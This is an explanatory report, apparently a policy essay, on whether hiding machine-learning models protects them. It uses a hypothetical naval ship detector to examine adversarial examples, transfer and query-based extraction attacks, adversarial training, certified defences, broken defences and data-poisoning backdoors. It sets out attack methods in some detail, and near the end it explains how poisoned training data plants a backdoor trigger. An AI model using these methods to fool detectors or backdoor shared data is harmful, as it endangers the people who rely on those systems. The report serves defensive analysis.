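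These barriers also hinder research. An engineer who improves training may need to know what a colleague has learned about data, but at level 5 no one is allowed to work in both of the most secret compartments. Participants largely agreed about levels 1 and 2. They disagreed about costly physical measures such as soundproofing and shielding. People from the intelligence world mostly considered these essential, while some from ordinary computer security doubted they were worth the money.

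RAND does not estimate how much security would slow research, but possible slowdowns can be compared with the measured lag. A laboratory that works 10 per cent slower loses 1.2 months of progress a year, so security that slows it this much increases its lead only if it delays rivals by more than 1.2 months a year. At 30 per cent the loss is 3.6 months, almost as long as the average lag Epoch AI measured. The case for secrecy is stronger if rivals advance mainly by copying the leader, because they then slow down when the leader does, and weaker if they mostly do their own research.

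Facilities for level 5 can take years to build, but some insights keep their value for only weeks, so a company that starts building now would be protecting insights it has not yet had. Levels 1 to 3 are easier to justify. The workshop's specialists judged that even amateurs could exploit leaked passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, and a company has good reasons to fix those weaknesses whatever its algorithms are worth.

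Secrecy can also prevent outsiders from checking a company's claims. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, using internal data that Anthropic had provided. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. Readers therefore cannot fully check whether progress has doubled in speed. If it has, a four-month lag now represents as much improvement as an eight-month lag did before, and a rival could fall further behind in ability while staying the same number of months behind.

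States on both sides are now trying to hold back methods. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of them involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases and offers simpler licensing for new open-source exports, so it would restrict unpublished methods without trying to take back methods rivals already have. Deploying a restricted model overseas would require a licence, but foreigners could still use the model through a website, app or programming interface. They could then train their own models on its answers, as Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing with Claude.

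## Experiments on whether hiding a model protects it

A rival that cannot match a model may still be able to fool it. Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the target model's internals, and black-box if not. They can attack the same model both ways to measure how much this knowledge helps. This tests step 4 of the argument, that knowing a defender's methods helps an attacker defeat them. Most of their experiments use programs that classify images or detect malicious software.

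### How tiny changes add up

Imagine a simple ship detector that examines an image of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results. It reports a ship if the total is above zero. Suppose every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and a picture of a destroyer scores +1.

An attacker who knows the weights can darken every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brighten every other pixel by the same amount. Nobody would notice such a small change in brightness. Each altered pixel lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, but there are 10,000 of them, so the score falls by 2, from +1 to −1, and the detector misses the destroyer. In general, if the attacker changes each pixel by ε, the score falls by

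ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

where w₁ to wₙ are the weights. The sum grows with the number of pixels, even though each change stays invisible.

Without the weights, the attacker doesn't know which pixels to darken and, guessing at random, makes changes that mostly cancel out. The score then typically moves by about 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02. Knowing the weights therefore makes the same faint alteration about a hundred times as effective.

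An attacker can also train a copy of the detector and use the copy's weights to choose how to change each pixel. If 80 per cent of those weights have the same sign as the detector's, 8,000 changes lower the score and 2,000 raise it, so the score falls by 1.2, which is still enough to hide the ship. If only 60 per cent match, the score falls by 0.4 and the attack fails, unless the attacker changes each pixel by more than 0.025. Keeping the weights secret therefore protects the detector only as far as the attacker's copy differs from it, and the attacker can make up for some of that difference with larger changes, which are easier to see.

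Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues proposed this explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). A neural network has no single weight for each pixel, so they used its gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's error. They raised or lowered every pixel's value by the same small amount, choosing the direction that increased the error. One type of network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

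The explanation is incomplete. It assumes that a network responds to small changes like a simple sum, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks depart from this more in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. The claim that attacks depend on many small changes has better support. *How Many Dimensions Are Required To Find an Adversarial Example* (Godfrey, 2023) found that attacks on a photograph classifier rarely succeed when the attacker can alter only a few input values, even by large amounts. In the ship example, an attacker limited to 100 pixels would have to change each one by more than half the brightness range.

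### From full access to none

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022) measured how much each piece of knowledge about a model helped an attacker. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the RAND Corporation trained a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes with 73 per cent accuracy. They then attacked it five times with Goodfellow's method, each time varying what the attacker knew about the network's weights, training data and architecture (the number and arrangement of its layers). An attacker who lacked the weights had to train a substitute network and attack that instead.

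| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Weights, training data and architecture | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

An attacker with full access cut the network's accuracy by 65 percentage points. Hiding everything from the attacker reduced that loss by only 10 points. When the team also blurred the attacker's training images to imitate a different camera, accuracy under attack rose to only 20 per cent.

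This experiment probably understates the value of secrecy, because Goodfellow's method changes the image in a single step and makes poor use of full access. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on a widely used network called ResNet-50. The altered images fooled ResNet-50 itself 49 per cent of the time and an unrelated network 55 per cent of the time, so knowing the target gave no advantage. When the attack took many smaller steps and recalculated the gradient after each one, its success rate rose to 99.6 per cent against ResNet-50 but fell to 36.5 per cent against the other network. Hiding a model may therefore protect it more against attacks that closely fit the model they were made on.

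Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, also separated the architecture from the training data. They trained five neural networks of the same design to read handwritten digits, each on a different set of 10,000 images. Images altered to fool one network fooled each of the others at least 49 per cent of the time. For logistic regression, a simple weighted sum much like the ship detector, the figure was over 94 per cent, presumably because such models learn similar weights even from different images. Images altered to fool other kinds of model fooled a neural network only 1 to 12 per cent of the time.

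### Learning from a model's answers

Attackers who know nothing about a model may still be able to query it. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed how much an attacker could do with such queries. The researchers uploaded images to MetaMind, an online service, which trained a digit classifier on them. MetaMind did not reveal the model's design or weights, only its label for any image they sent.

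Playing the attacker, the researchers asked MetaMind to label just 150 images and trained a substitute network on the answers. They then altered the images to learn more about where the model's labels changed, and repeated the process. After six rounds the substitute read only 81 per cent of digits correctly, but images altered to fool it also fooled MetaMind's model 84 per cent of the time. When the researchers started instead with 100 digits they had written on a laptop trackpad, the substitute was only 67 per cent accurate, but its images still fooled MetaMind's model 79 per cent of the time.

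They then attacked models hosted by Amazon and Google, using 800 queries for each. Amazon's model misclassified 96 per cent of the altered images and Google's 89 per cent. In a test on traffic signs, where the target was a model on their own computers, the rate was between 64 and 69 per cent. These rates are high partly because the researchers allowed large changes, up to 30 per cent of the brightness range for each pixel in the tests on digits and signs. That limit was about ten times as large as in the best recent experiment on transfer, though people could still recognise the images.

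Researchers call this kind of copying model extraction. Lohn (*Hacking AI*, 2020) defines it as recording a model's inputs and outputs until the attacker can build a close copy, and considers it dangerous mainly because the copy makes other attacks easier. Companies that distil a rival's language model also learn from its answers, but they need a copy that works well. An attacker who only wants to fool the model can use a much worse copy, as long as it makes similar mistakes. A limit on questions that hinders a company trying to copy a product may therefore do little to stop such an attacker.

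Lohn, who also worked on the RAND study, wrote his primer for policymakers. Papernot gave similar advice in 2017, telling GCN, a magazine for public-sector technology staff, that government agencies should assume motivated adversaries can reverse-engineer any model they can interact with, even in a limited way. Navy A's ship detector is better protected than MetaMind's classifier because B must make a voyage for each query, and 800 voyages would take years.

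### Why attacks transfer without any questions

An attacker who cannot query a model has to collect data, train a substitute on it and hope the substitute resembles the target. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, studied when this works. They trained the target on 5,900 images of handwritten eights and nines and the substitute on 5,900 different ones, without letting the attacker query the target. They repeated this with several kinds of model, both simple and complex.

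They identified three factors. Targets whose output changes sharply when the input changes slightly are easier to fool, whatever substitute the attacker uses. Attacks also transfer better when the two models' gradients point in similar directions. They measured this by the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The copy of the ship detector with 80 per cent of the signs right has a cosine of 0.6, which is why its attack lowered the score by 1.2 instead of 2. Finally, simple substitutes worked better than complex ones, because a complex model's gradients depend more on the particular examples in its training data.

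Attacks built with simple substitutes transferred about as well when the researchers trained the substitutes on only a fifth of the attacker's images. This weakens the case for relying on private data. Navy B needs fifteen years of labelled images to build a detector as good as A's, but it may need far fewer images to find patterns that fool A's detector.

For malicious software, Demontis and colleagues used a collection of Android apps and represented each app by 5,000 features, such as the permissions it requests. The attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app but could not remove any, since that might stop it working. Attacks again transferred between models, but random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, resisted much better than they had with digits. An attack on an image can change nearly every pixel and so affect every tree, while adding 30 features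 to an app will probably leave most trees unaffected.

### Measurements from 2026

How often an attack built on one model fools another varies widely with the method and the target. Wang and colleagues compared more than a hundred attack methods by altering 1,000 photographs to fool ResNet-50 and then trying them on other networks. They limited each change to about 6 per cent of the brightness range. Most methods fooled ResNet-50 nearly every time. A basic multi-step method fooled seven other undefended networks between 8 and 37 per cent of the time, compared with between 46 and 85 per cent for one of the best newer methods. Secrecy therefore protected a model less as attack methods improved, even when the defender changed nothing.

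It is usually harder to make an unseen model give a particular wrong answer than just any wrong answer. One method in the benchmark succeeded every time on ResNet-50 but only 1 to 14 per cent of the time on the seven other networks. The best method managed 42 to 94 per cent. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) uses a more lenient test, which counts a success if the chosen wrong answer is among a model's five best guesses. Its three methods succeeded on average 21 to 30 per cent of the time across five unseen models. Navy B would therefore probably find it easier to make A's detector overlook a destroyer than to make it report a trawler.

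The most informative recent experiment concerns deepfake detectors, programs that tell manipulated pictures of faces from real ones. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 of them, one for every combination of six architectures, five training datasets and two ways of pretraining. In pretraining, a network learns from a large general collection of images before its owner trains it for a specific task. They altered the same 2,000 fake images to fool each detector, once with each of two attack methods, changing each pixel by no more than 3 per cent of the brightness range. Then they tried all 240,000 altered images on every detector.

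With full access to the detector, one method succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time and the other nearly 100 per cent. When the researchers tried an image on a detector other than the one they had made it for, the average success rate was 7 per cent with one method and 20 per cent with the other. An attacker who picks a substitute detector blindly and has one attempt will therefore usually fail.

An attacker who can try many substitutes succeeds more often. For each fake image, the researchers checked whether any of the altered versions fooled the target. They left out substitutes that had the target's architecture or had been trained on all of its fake training images. At least one version fooled the target for 64 per cent of images on average, and for 96 per cent when the researchers left out only the target itself.

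Mamede and colleagues describe these figures as upper bounds, and they apply to an attacker who gets many attempts. For the 64 per cent figure, the experiment allowed the attacker 60 to 80 versions of each image. A forger who can upload pictures to a website until one gets through may come close to that rate, but one who must succeed at the first attempt will not. The 7 per cent and 64 per cent figures are for the same hidden detectors, so the value of hiding them depends mainly on how many attempts the attacker gets and whether the attacker can see which ones worked.

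Even before anyone attacked them, most of the detectors did well on the type of fake they had trained on and much worse on others. Better detectors might share fewer weaknesses, or they might share more because they would all have learned the same reliable signs of forgery.

### Printed patterns, cars and aerial cameras

Hiding a model may help more outside the laboratory, where attackers face other difficulties too. Dumitras expected attacks on a completely hidden system to be hard. Most of the experiments above did not test that, because the attacker had data very similar to the defender's and put altered images straight into the model. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) cites research showing that transfer can fall substantially when the attacker's images come from a different source, the architecture differs, or the classes appear in different proportions. The same research found that simple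 alterations not tailored to any model could still work, and secrecy does not protect against those.

Attacks are harder to carry out with physical objects, even for someone with full knowledge of the model. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, used complete access to a detector to design printed patterns that would hide cars from it in aerial views. In digital images, strips placed around the car worked best, cutting the detector's confidence score for the car by about 86 per cent. Outdoors, a sheet about 1.2 metres long on the roof worked better than the strips, probably because it was more consistently visible to the camera. Simulating weather while designing the patterns did not reliably improve them.

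An attacker who has stolen a detector's weights therefore still needs to test a pattern with a real camera at a realistic height. Navy B could do this in its own harbour with its own aircraft, though A's satellites might photograph the test.

Tests on commercial cars provide evidence on both sides. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) consistently fooled a commercial system on the road, using altered printed signs made without any access to the car's model. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on several commercial systems. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions, but overall success was much lower than earlier research had suggested. One likely reason is that many systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so an attacker has to fool the camera for longer. Academic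 attackers had not accounted for this feature, which was part of the software around the model.

Zhang and colleagues similarly judged that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies, partly because attackers need to know so much. That seems to conflict with their own experiment, in which an attacker with no knowledge of the model did almost as well as one with full access to it. Both findings can hold if the knowledge that matters most in the field concerns the cameras, their resolution and the other sensors that check a sighting. Zhang and colleagues also point out that an enemy can often hide something more cheaply and effectively by ordinary means. Navy B might do better with a large plain tarpaulin than with a calculated pattern.

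### Spying on a model before the attack

If outsiders find a model hard to fool, they have more reason to steal it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argues that this could change how states spy on each other. To deceive a machine-learning defence reliably, an attacker must know a specific flaw in it, which is hard to find if the defender does not expose the system. The attacker may therefore need to break into the defender's networks to study the model or plant a flaw in it long before any attack, perhaps while engineers are still developing the model.

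CSET sees a similar incentive for defenders. Changing a model to resist one deception may make it vulnerable to another, so a defender may want to break into the attacker's networks to learn which deception to prepare for. A state that discovers an intruder cannot easily tell whether the intruder's motive is defensive, and in a crisis it may assume the worst. CSET calls this forecast speculative.

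The deepfake results support its premise for an attacker who has only one chance. Stealing the model would raise that attacker's success rate from 20 per cent or less to nearly 100. Navy B would be in this position if it had to slip one ship past A's satellites on the first day of a war. A criminal who can send a thousand altered files to a spam filter has much less reason to steal the model first.

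*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) notes that for an attacker already inside a network, ordinary hacking is often more practical than calculating adversarial examples. An intruder in A's operational network could, for example, delete the sightings. CSET's argument is stronger when the attacker can reach the developer but not the deployed system. Lohn gives the example of an attacker who breaks into the company that designed a spy drone, learns how its model works, and then fools the drone without touching it.

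Keeping a model secret therefore moves some of the contest to the places where people build and store it. If Navy A hides its detector from the public but leaves the weights on a contractor's poorly guarded server, it gains little.

### Hiding the algorithm and hiding the trained model

An attack calculated for one trained model may fail against another built with the same public algorithm. The RAND and deepfake experiments can be used to estimate separately how much hiding each ingredient helps. In the table, the RAND column shows how many points of accuracy the defender saved by hiding each ingredient. The deepfake column shows, for each of the two methods of attack, how much the attacker's average success rose when the substitute shared that ingredient with the target.

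| What the defender hides | RAND's photograph classifier | Deepfake detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 3 to 6 points | 22 or 13 points |
| Training data | 2 to 5 points | 3 or 19 points |
| Type of pretraining | Not tested | 9 or 21 points |
| Weights, from an attacker who knows the training data and architecture | 2 points | Not tested |

The figures for pretraining matter because many developers start from the same few open-weight models. Mamede and colleagues suggest that models built from these inherit weaknesses that later training does not remove. If Navy A started from a popular open-weight model, its detector may have some of these weaknesses, even though its final weights and its images are secret. B could then exploit them without knowing anything about A's own work.

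Architecture is the item on this list closest to a public algorithm, and hiding it clearly hindered an attacker who had only one substitute model. But the defender is then hiding only which public design it chose, and few designs are popular. The deepfake attacker could cover every combination with 60 detectors, so keeping the choice secret protects the defender only as much as a very short key would.

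Hiding the trained model helps more than hiding its design, especially against an attacker with few attempts. In the deepfake experiment, attackers who had the target's weights succeeded almost every time, while those who had only one substitute model succeeded 7 to 20 per cent of the time on average. An attacker who can see the model's answers can recover much of that lost success, as Papernot and colleagues did with MetaMind. Navy A would therefore gain little by concealing that it uses a well-known network design. It should guard the file of weights more closely, and avoid reacting to sightings in ways that let B learn which disguises worked.

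## Experiments on making models harder to fool

Hiding a detector stops helping once a spy copies its weights or an attacker can make enough attempts. Navy A therefore also wants a detector that works against an enemy who knows it well. One assumption in step 5 of the argument is that A can build such a detector without giving up too much accuracy. Researchers have measured this loss of accuracy in hundreds of defended models.

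### Describing the attacker

No system resists every attack, so engineers have to write down which attacks theirs should survive. An adversarial model does this by specifying the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. The table gives one for the ship detector, with invented figures.

| Part of the model | Navy B as the attacker |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get one destroyer past the satellites on a chosen day. The detector only has to miss it. |
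| Knowledge | The public network design and toolkit, but not A's final weights, images or alert settings |
| Access | Unlimited tests on B's own copy, and five voyages a year against the real detector |
| Budget | Patterned tarpaulins over a third of the deck, which must work in rain and from several angles |

A's engineers can turn this description into a simulation. They paste computer-generated tarpaulins onto images of destroyers, vary the weather and the angle, run published attack software to find the patterns that best fool the detector, and count the ships it misses. Then they repeat the test as if B had stolen the weights. If the detector does well the first time and badly the second, its safety depends on keeping the weights secret.

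Most laboratory tests set a simpler limit, letting the attacker change every pixel slightly, usually by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, or about 3 per cent. This limit makes results easy to compare, but it doesn't describe a tarpaulin, which changes a few pixels a lot and doesn't change the pixels showing the sea.

Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, then at Washington University, tested whether a simplified attacker is good enough to train against, and described the results at the National Academies workshop on AI in computer security. His team used EvadeML to attack programs that detect malicious PDF files. EvadeML adds, removes and replaces parts of a malicious file until the file gets past the detector. The simplified attacker could instead change any feature the detector measured, even if no working file could have the resulting features.

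Training against this unrealistic attacker made one detector, PDFRate, nearly 100 per cent robust to EvadeML, though it did worse on ordinary files. Another detector, Hidost, reached only about 70 per cent. The team then identified the 7 of Hidost's roughly 1,000 features that an attacker must keep for the file to do harm. Barring the simplified attacker from changing them raised Hidost's robustness to 100 per cent. This kind of training also stopped a custom attack that defeated a detector trained on EvadeML itself. Getting the attacker's constraints right therefore seems to matter more than copying one known attack. For Navy A, a destroyer's length is such a constraint, because B can repaint the deck but can't shorten the ship.

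### Training on attacks

The most reliable defence so far is adversarial training, in which a model learns from images that an attacker has altered to fool it. The trainer looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a training image, y is its correct label, f_θ is the model, and L measures the model's error. In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the change δ to each image that produces the largest error without altering any pixel by more than the limit. In the outer minimum, the trainer adjusts the weights to make the average of these worst errors as small as possible.

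In practice, software alters a batch of images in about ten small steps to fool the model, the trainer updates the weights on the altered images, and the software attacks the updated model with the next batch. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. If A's detector normally takes three days to train, adversarial training on the same images would take nearly a month.

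RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended image classifiers with a standard set of four attacks. In its best-known test, models sort small photographs into ten classes, and the attacker may change each pixel by up to about 3 per cent. In the April 2026 version, an undefended model scores 94.8 per cent on unaltered images and 0 per cent under attack. The best defended model, by Bartoldson and colleagues, scores 93.7 per cent on unaltered images and 73.7 per cent under attack. An early adversarially trained model from 2018 scored 44 per cent under attack, so the defence has improved a great deal. But the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, which suggests that progress has slowed or moved elsewhere.

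Defended models seem to lose very little ordinary accuracy when compared with RobustBench's own undefended model, but the loss is larger when they are compared with the best undefended models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) made that second comparison for 186 defended models. The best undefended models score 99.5 per cent on the same photographs, nearly six points more than the record holder. The loss is greater on harder tests, including one with 100 classes on RobustBench and one with 1,000.

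| Number of classes | Limit on change per pixel | Best defended model, unaltered images | Best defended model, under attack | Best undefended model, unaltered images | Break-even share of attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1% | 93.7% | 73.7% | 99.5% | 7% |
| 100 | 3.1% | 75.2% | 42.7% | 96.1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 1.6% | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 16% |

The last column follows from the others. Suppose the defence costs *c* points of accuracy on ordinary images and keeps *r* per cent accuracy under attack, while the undefended model gets every attacked image wrong. The defended model then makes fewer mistakes overall if the share of attacked images exceeds

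c / (c + r)

Undefended models have higher ordinary accuracy partly because they have better designs and more training data. When Bunzel compared models of the same or similar design, the defended ones were on average 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate, depending on the test. A navy choosing which model to install would still compare the best defended model with the best undefended one.

The calculation counts all mistakes equally, which is more appropriate for sorting photos than for naval warfare. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman 2021) compares a self-driving car that crashes once in a million miles but is easy to fool with one that crashes once in 100,000 miles but is harder to fool. A developer who thinks an attack is unlikely could reasonably choose the first. But Navy A can't treat the share of disguised ships as fixed, because B will disguise more ships if disguises work.

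More computing power won't close the remaining gap any time soon. The record model learned from 300 million synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance on the ten-class test with the same methods would take about 10^30 operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. They also predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90 per cent. The last ten points reflect a fault in the test. About a tenth of the altered images no longer looked like what their labels said, so people did no better than about 90 per cent either.

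Adversarial training on faint changes to every pixel also gives a model only limited protection against other kinds of change. In *Auto-ART*, Talluri (2026) tested leading models against several kinds of alteration and found that their accuracy under the worst kind was 23.5 points below their average. Talluri also cites a 2023 study of 16 models and nine attacks, in which the models did worse than random guessing when the attacker could pick the best attack. Navy A should therefore train its model on simulated tarpaulins, and should not assume that a high score on RobustBench means the model will resist real ones.

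### What a certificate guarantees

A defence that survives today's attacks may fail against tomorrow's. Certified defences avoid this by proving that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's answer. The most widely used is randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and two colleagues put on a firm footing in 2019. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the model on each, and takes the most common answer. If a share *p* of all possible noisy copies gives that answer, and *p* is more than half, then the answer is safe against any change smaller than

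R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above average that marks off a share *p* of a bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels.

The simple detector described earlier, with 10,000 pixels and weights of ±0.02, gave a destroyer a score of +1. Noise with a σ of 0.25 gives the score a standard deviation of 0.25 × 0.02 × √10,000 = 0.5. The threshold of zero is two standard deviations below +1, so the detector reports a ship in about 97.7 per cent of noisy copies. The certificate is R = 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

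A change of size 0.5 spread evenly over 10,000 pixels alters each pixel by 0.005. The attack that hid this destroyer altered each pixel by 0.01, which is a change of size 1, so the certificate does not cover it. A tarpaulin that alters 100 pixels by half the brightness range makes a change of size 5, ten times the guaranteed limit. For such a simple detector, smoothing only measures the robustness it already has. Smoothing can make a neural network more robust, especially one trained on noisy images, but the network must still recognise ships through the noise.

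The certificate holds whatever the attacker knows, so publishing the method and the weights does not weaken it. However, running the model on 1,000 noisy copies of every image takes about 1,000 times as much computing as running it once. Even if all 1,000 copies give the same answer, the defender can be 99.9 per cent confident only that *p* is at least 0.993, which limits R to 0.62 at this noise level. With 100,000 copies, the limit rises only to 0.95.

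Cohen's team certified 49 per cent of photographs in the 1,000-class test against changes of size 0.5, using a model that was right on 67 per cent of unaltered ones. Each photograph has about 150,000 colour values, so a change of that size alters each value by about a tenth of one per cent if it is spread evenly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that the certified limits are typically smaller than changes people cannot see. Guarantees against the usual 3 per cent change per pixel reduce accuracy even more. One model on RobustBench that uses a different method is guaranteed right on 32 per cent of the ten-class photographs and is right on only 45 per cent of the unaltered ones.

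### Defences that only hid the weakness

Many other defences have looked better than these, but most have failed. Attack software usually follows the model's gradient, so a defence can look strong by spoiling the gradient without removing the weakness.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the detector reads the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attack software can't use it to improve the attack. But a larger change that moves many pixels to the next level may still hide the ship.

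Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how to get around such obstacles. Their software rounds the image as usual, but calculates the gradient as if rounding had left the image unchanged. Because the rounded image is close to the original, this approximate gradient is good enough to guide the attack. If a defence makes random changes, the software averages the gradient over many random draws.

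"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on obscured gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Four of the seven fell to 0 per cent accuracy. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training, and the better of them kept 47 per cent accuracy.

The paper also lists warning signs that any defender can check for. An attacker who sees the gradient should do at least as well as one who does not, and an attacker who may change the image without limit should always succeed. If the detector in Navy A's test still finds ships after the attacker was free to replace the whole picture with empty sea, the attack software is faulty.

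Researchers learned to test their defences against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence, but this helped less than they had hoped. In 2020 a group broke 13 more defences, although their inventors had already tried adaptive attacks on them. By 2025 researchers had shown that more than thirty published defences were ineffective, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

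Recent tests show how much an attacker can still gain by knowing the defence. The table's first column of figures gives accuracy under an attack that ignores some or all of the defence, and the second gives accuracy under an attack designed to defeat the defence.

| Defence | Test | Standard attack | Informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised ensemble (2024) | Photographs in 10 classes | 62% | 11% |
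| Randomised ensemble (2024) | Photographs in 100 classes | 48% | 14% |
| Image compression (2026) | Web-shop pages read by an AI agent | 40% | 8% |
| Added noise (2026) | Web-shop pages read by an AI agent | 40% | 12% |
| Detector based on a planted backdoor (2026) | Photographs in 1,000 classes | 40% | 27% |

The ensemble results come from Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The defence combines a model's predictions for several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions. It had seemed convincing partly because attacks on it produced patterns that people could recognise, such as cat-like shapes when the attacker wanted the answer "cat". Zhang and colleagues' attack replaced the defence's unusual method of combining predictions with a simple average, created images to fool this simplified version,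 and then used them on the real system. An earlier version of the attack contained an error that allowed changes to the images ten times too large, so testers' results need checking as well.

The figures for compression and noise come from *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026). Wenke Lee of Georgia Tech had recommended image compression at the National Academies workshop because it removes fine detail, where many attacks are hidden. Compression does remove those attacks, but an attacker who expects it can make changes to the image that survive. The 2026 test used only 60 web pages, so its margin of error is wide, but the fall from 40 to 8 per cent is too large to be chance.

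The last defence in the table held up better. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) reports 27 per cent accuracy under the informed attack, compared with 0.3 per cent for the undefended model. When the attacker put more effort into evading the detector, accuracy rose to 35 per cent, because the attacker put less effort into causing errors. A tester who tried only that setting would have overestimated the defence.

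The difference between the two columns is a rough measure of how much each defence relied on secrecy. Compression lost 32 of its 40 points once the attacker knew about it, so a navy using it would have to keep that as secret as the weights. Many systems sold as robust rely partly on secret algorithms, so they don't fit neatly into Step 5's contrast between the two. Adversarial training is different because its inventors test it from the start against an attacker with full knowledge of the system.

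Clean-up programs based on image generators have had the same problem. They add noise to an image and then use the generator to remove it, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes too. *TARO* (2026) reports that two of them scored 0 per cent under DiffBreak, a 2025 attack designed for such defences. The paper's own clean-up method did much better, but new defences usually look good until other people attack them. Safeguards meant to stop language models from giving harmful answers have also repeatedly failed against attackers who adapt.

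### Ensembles and changing models

A defender might use several models in case one is fooled, but *CARE* (2024) found that earlier studies disagree on whether this makes security software more robust. The best results come from combining models with different strengths. One ensemble on RobustBench combines an adversarially trained network with an ordinary accurate one and scores 95.2 per cent on unaltered images and 69.7 per cent under attack. Compared with the best single model, it is 1.5 points more accurate on unaltered images but four points less accurate under attack, and the defender has to run two large networks.

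Switching between models at random works only if no single disguise fools them all, as in the game with two ship detectors. Retraining the same design does not seem to make the models different enough. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tested a defender who publishes one version of a model and secretly uses another, trained from a different random starting point. Attacks on the public version still worked on the secret one. When the attacker trained more versions and attacked them all together, the attacks worked nearly as well as if the attacker had the secret model.

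Making models robust may also make them more alike. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, built attacks against one clean-up program and tried them on others based on filtering, compression and image generation. On average the attacks succeeded 80 per cent of the time while changing each pixel by less than 2 per cent. The researchers also found shared weaknesses among adversarially trained classifiers, even ones with different designs, which they attribute to the similar behaviour that such training aims for.

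The 80 per cent figure probably overstates the danger to a private system, because every clean-up program used the same classifier and the attacker therefore already had half of the target system. Still, Navy A can't assume that using a published defence in a private way makes a secret detector safe, since B could first attack a public model with the same defence. The finding also complicates Hoffman's advice to use several different systems, because systems with different names and designs may share weaknesses. A would have to test disguises made for each detector on all the others.

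Power-grid researchers have gone further by changing the defence over time. An attacker can falsify sensor readings so that operators misjudge the state of the grid. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) proposes using a pool of detection models and replacing them periodically, so that what the attacker has learned goes out of date. The pool takes more resources to train, and each model must still be accurate on genuine readings.

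Attackers can learn to evade a defense whose changes follow a pattern. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) simulated attackers who collected readings after each change and trained a model on them. The more readings they had, the fewer of their attacks the grid's error checks detected. Detection fell most sharply when the operator always chose changes by weighing cost against benefit, presumably because the same changes kept recurring. Navy A would face this problem if it replaced its detectors on a fixed schedule from a small pool. It would do better to vary the images and designs used for each replacement.

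### Backdoors in shared data and components

All these defences are designed for attacks made after training. An attacker can also act earlier and plant a backdoor, a hidden response that the model gives only when its input contains a particular signal. For example, B might add several hundred pictures to a public image collection, each showing a ship with a yellow cross on its deck but labelled as empty sea. A detector trained on that collection could detect other ships normally but miss ships with a yellow cross.

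Ordinary testing won't reveal the backdoor. If none of A's 10,000 test images shows a yellow cross, a detector with the backdoor can score exactly as well as one without it. Shared components give B a new way to attack here, because B only needs to contribute to something that A downloads. It doesn't need to copy A's detector or learn anything about it.

Lee described a simple version of such an attack at the National Academies workshop. His team sent fake network traffic alongside a real computer worm, so that a program meant to learn the worm's pattern also learned from the fake traffic. This made the program useless for detecting the worm, although nobody had changed its code.

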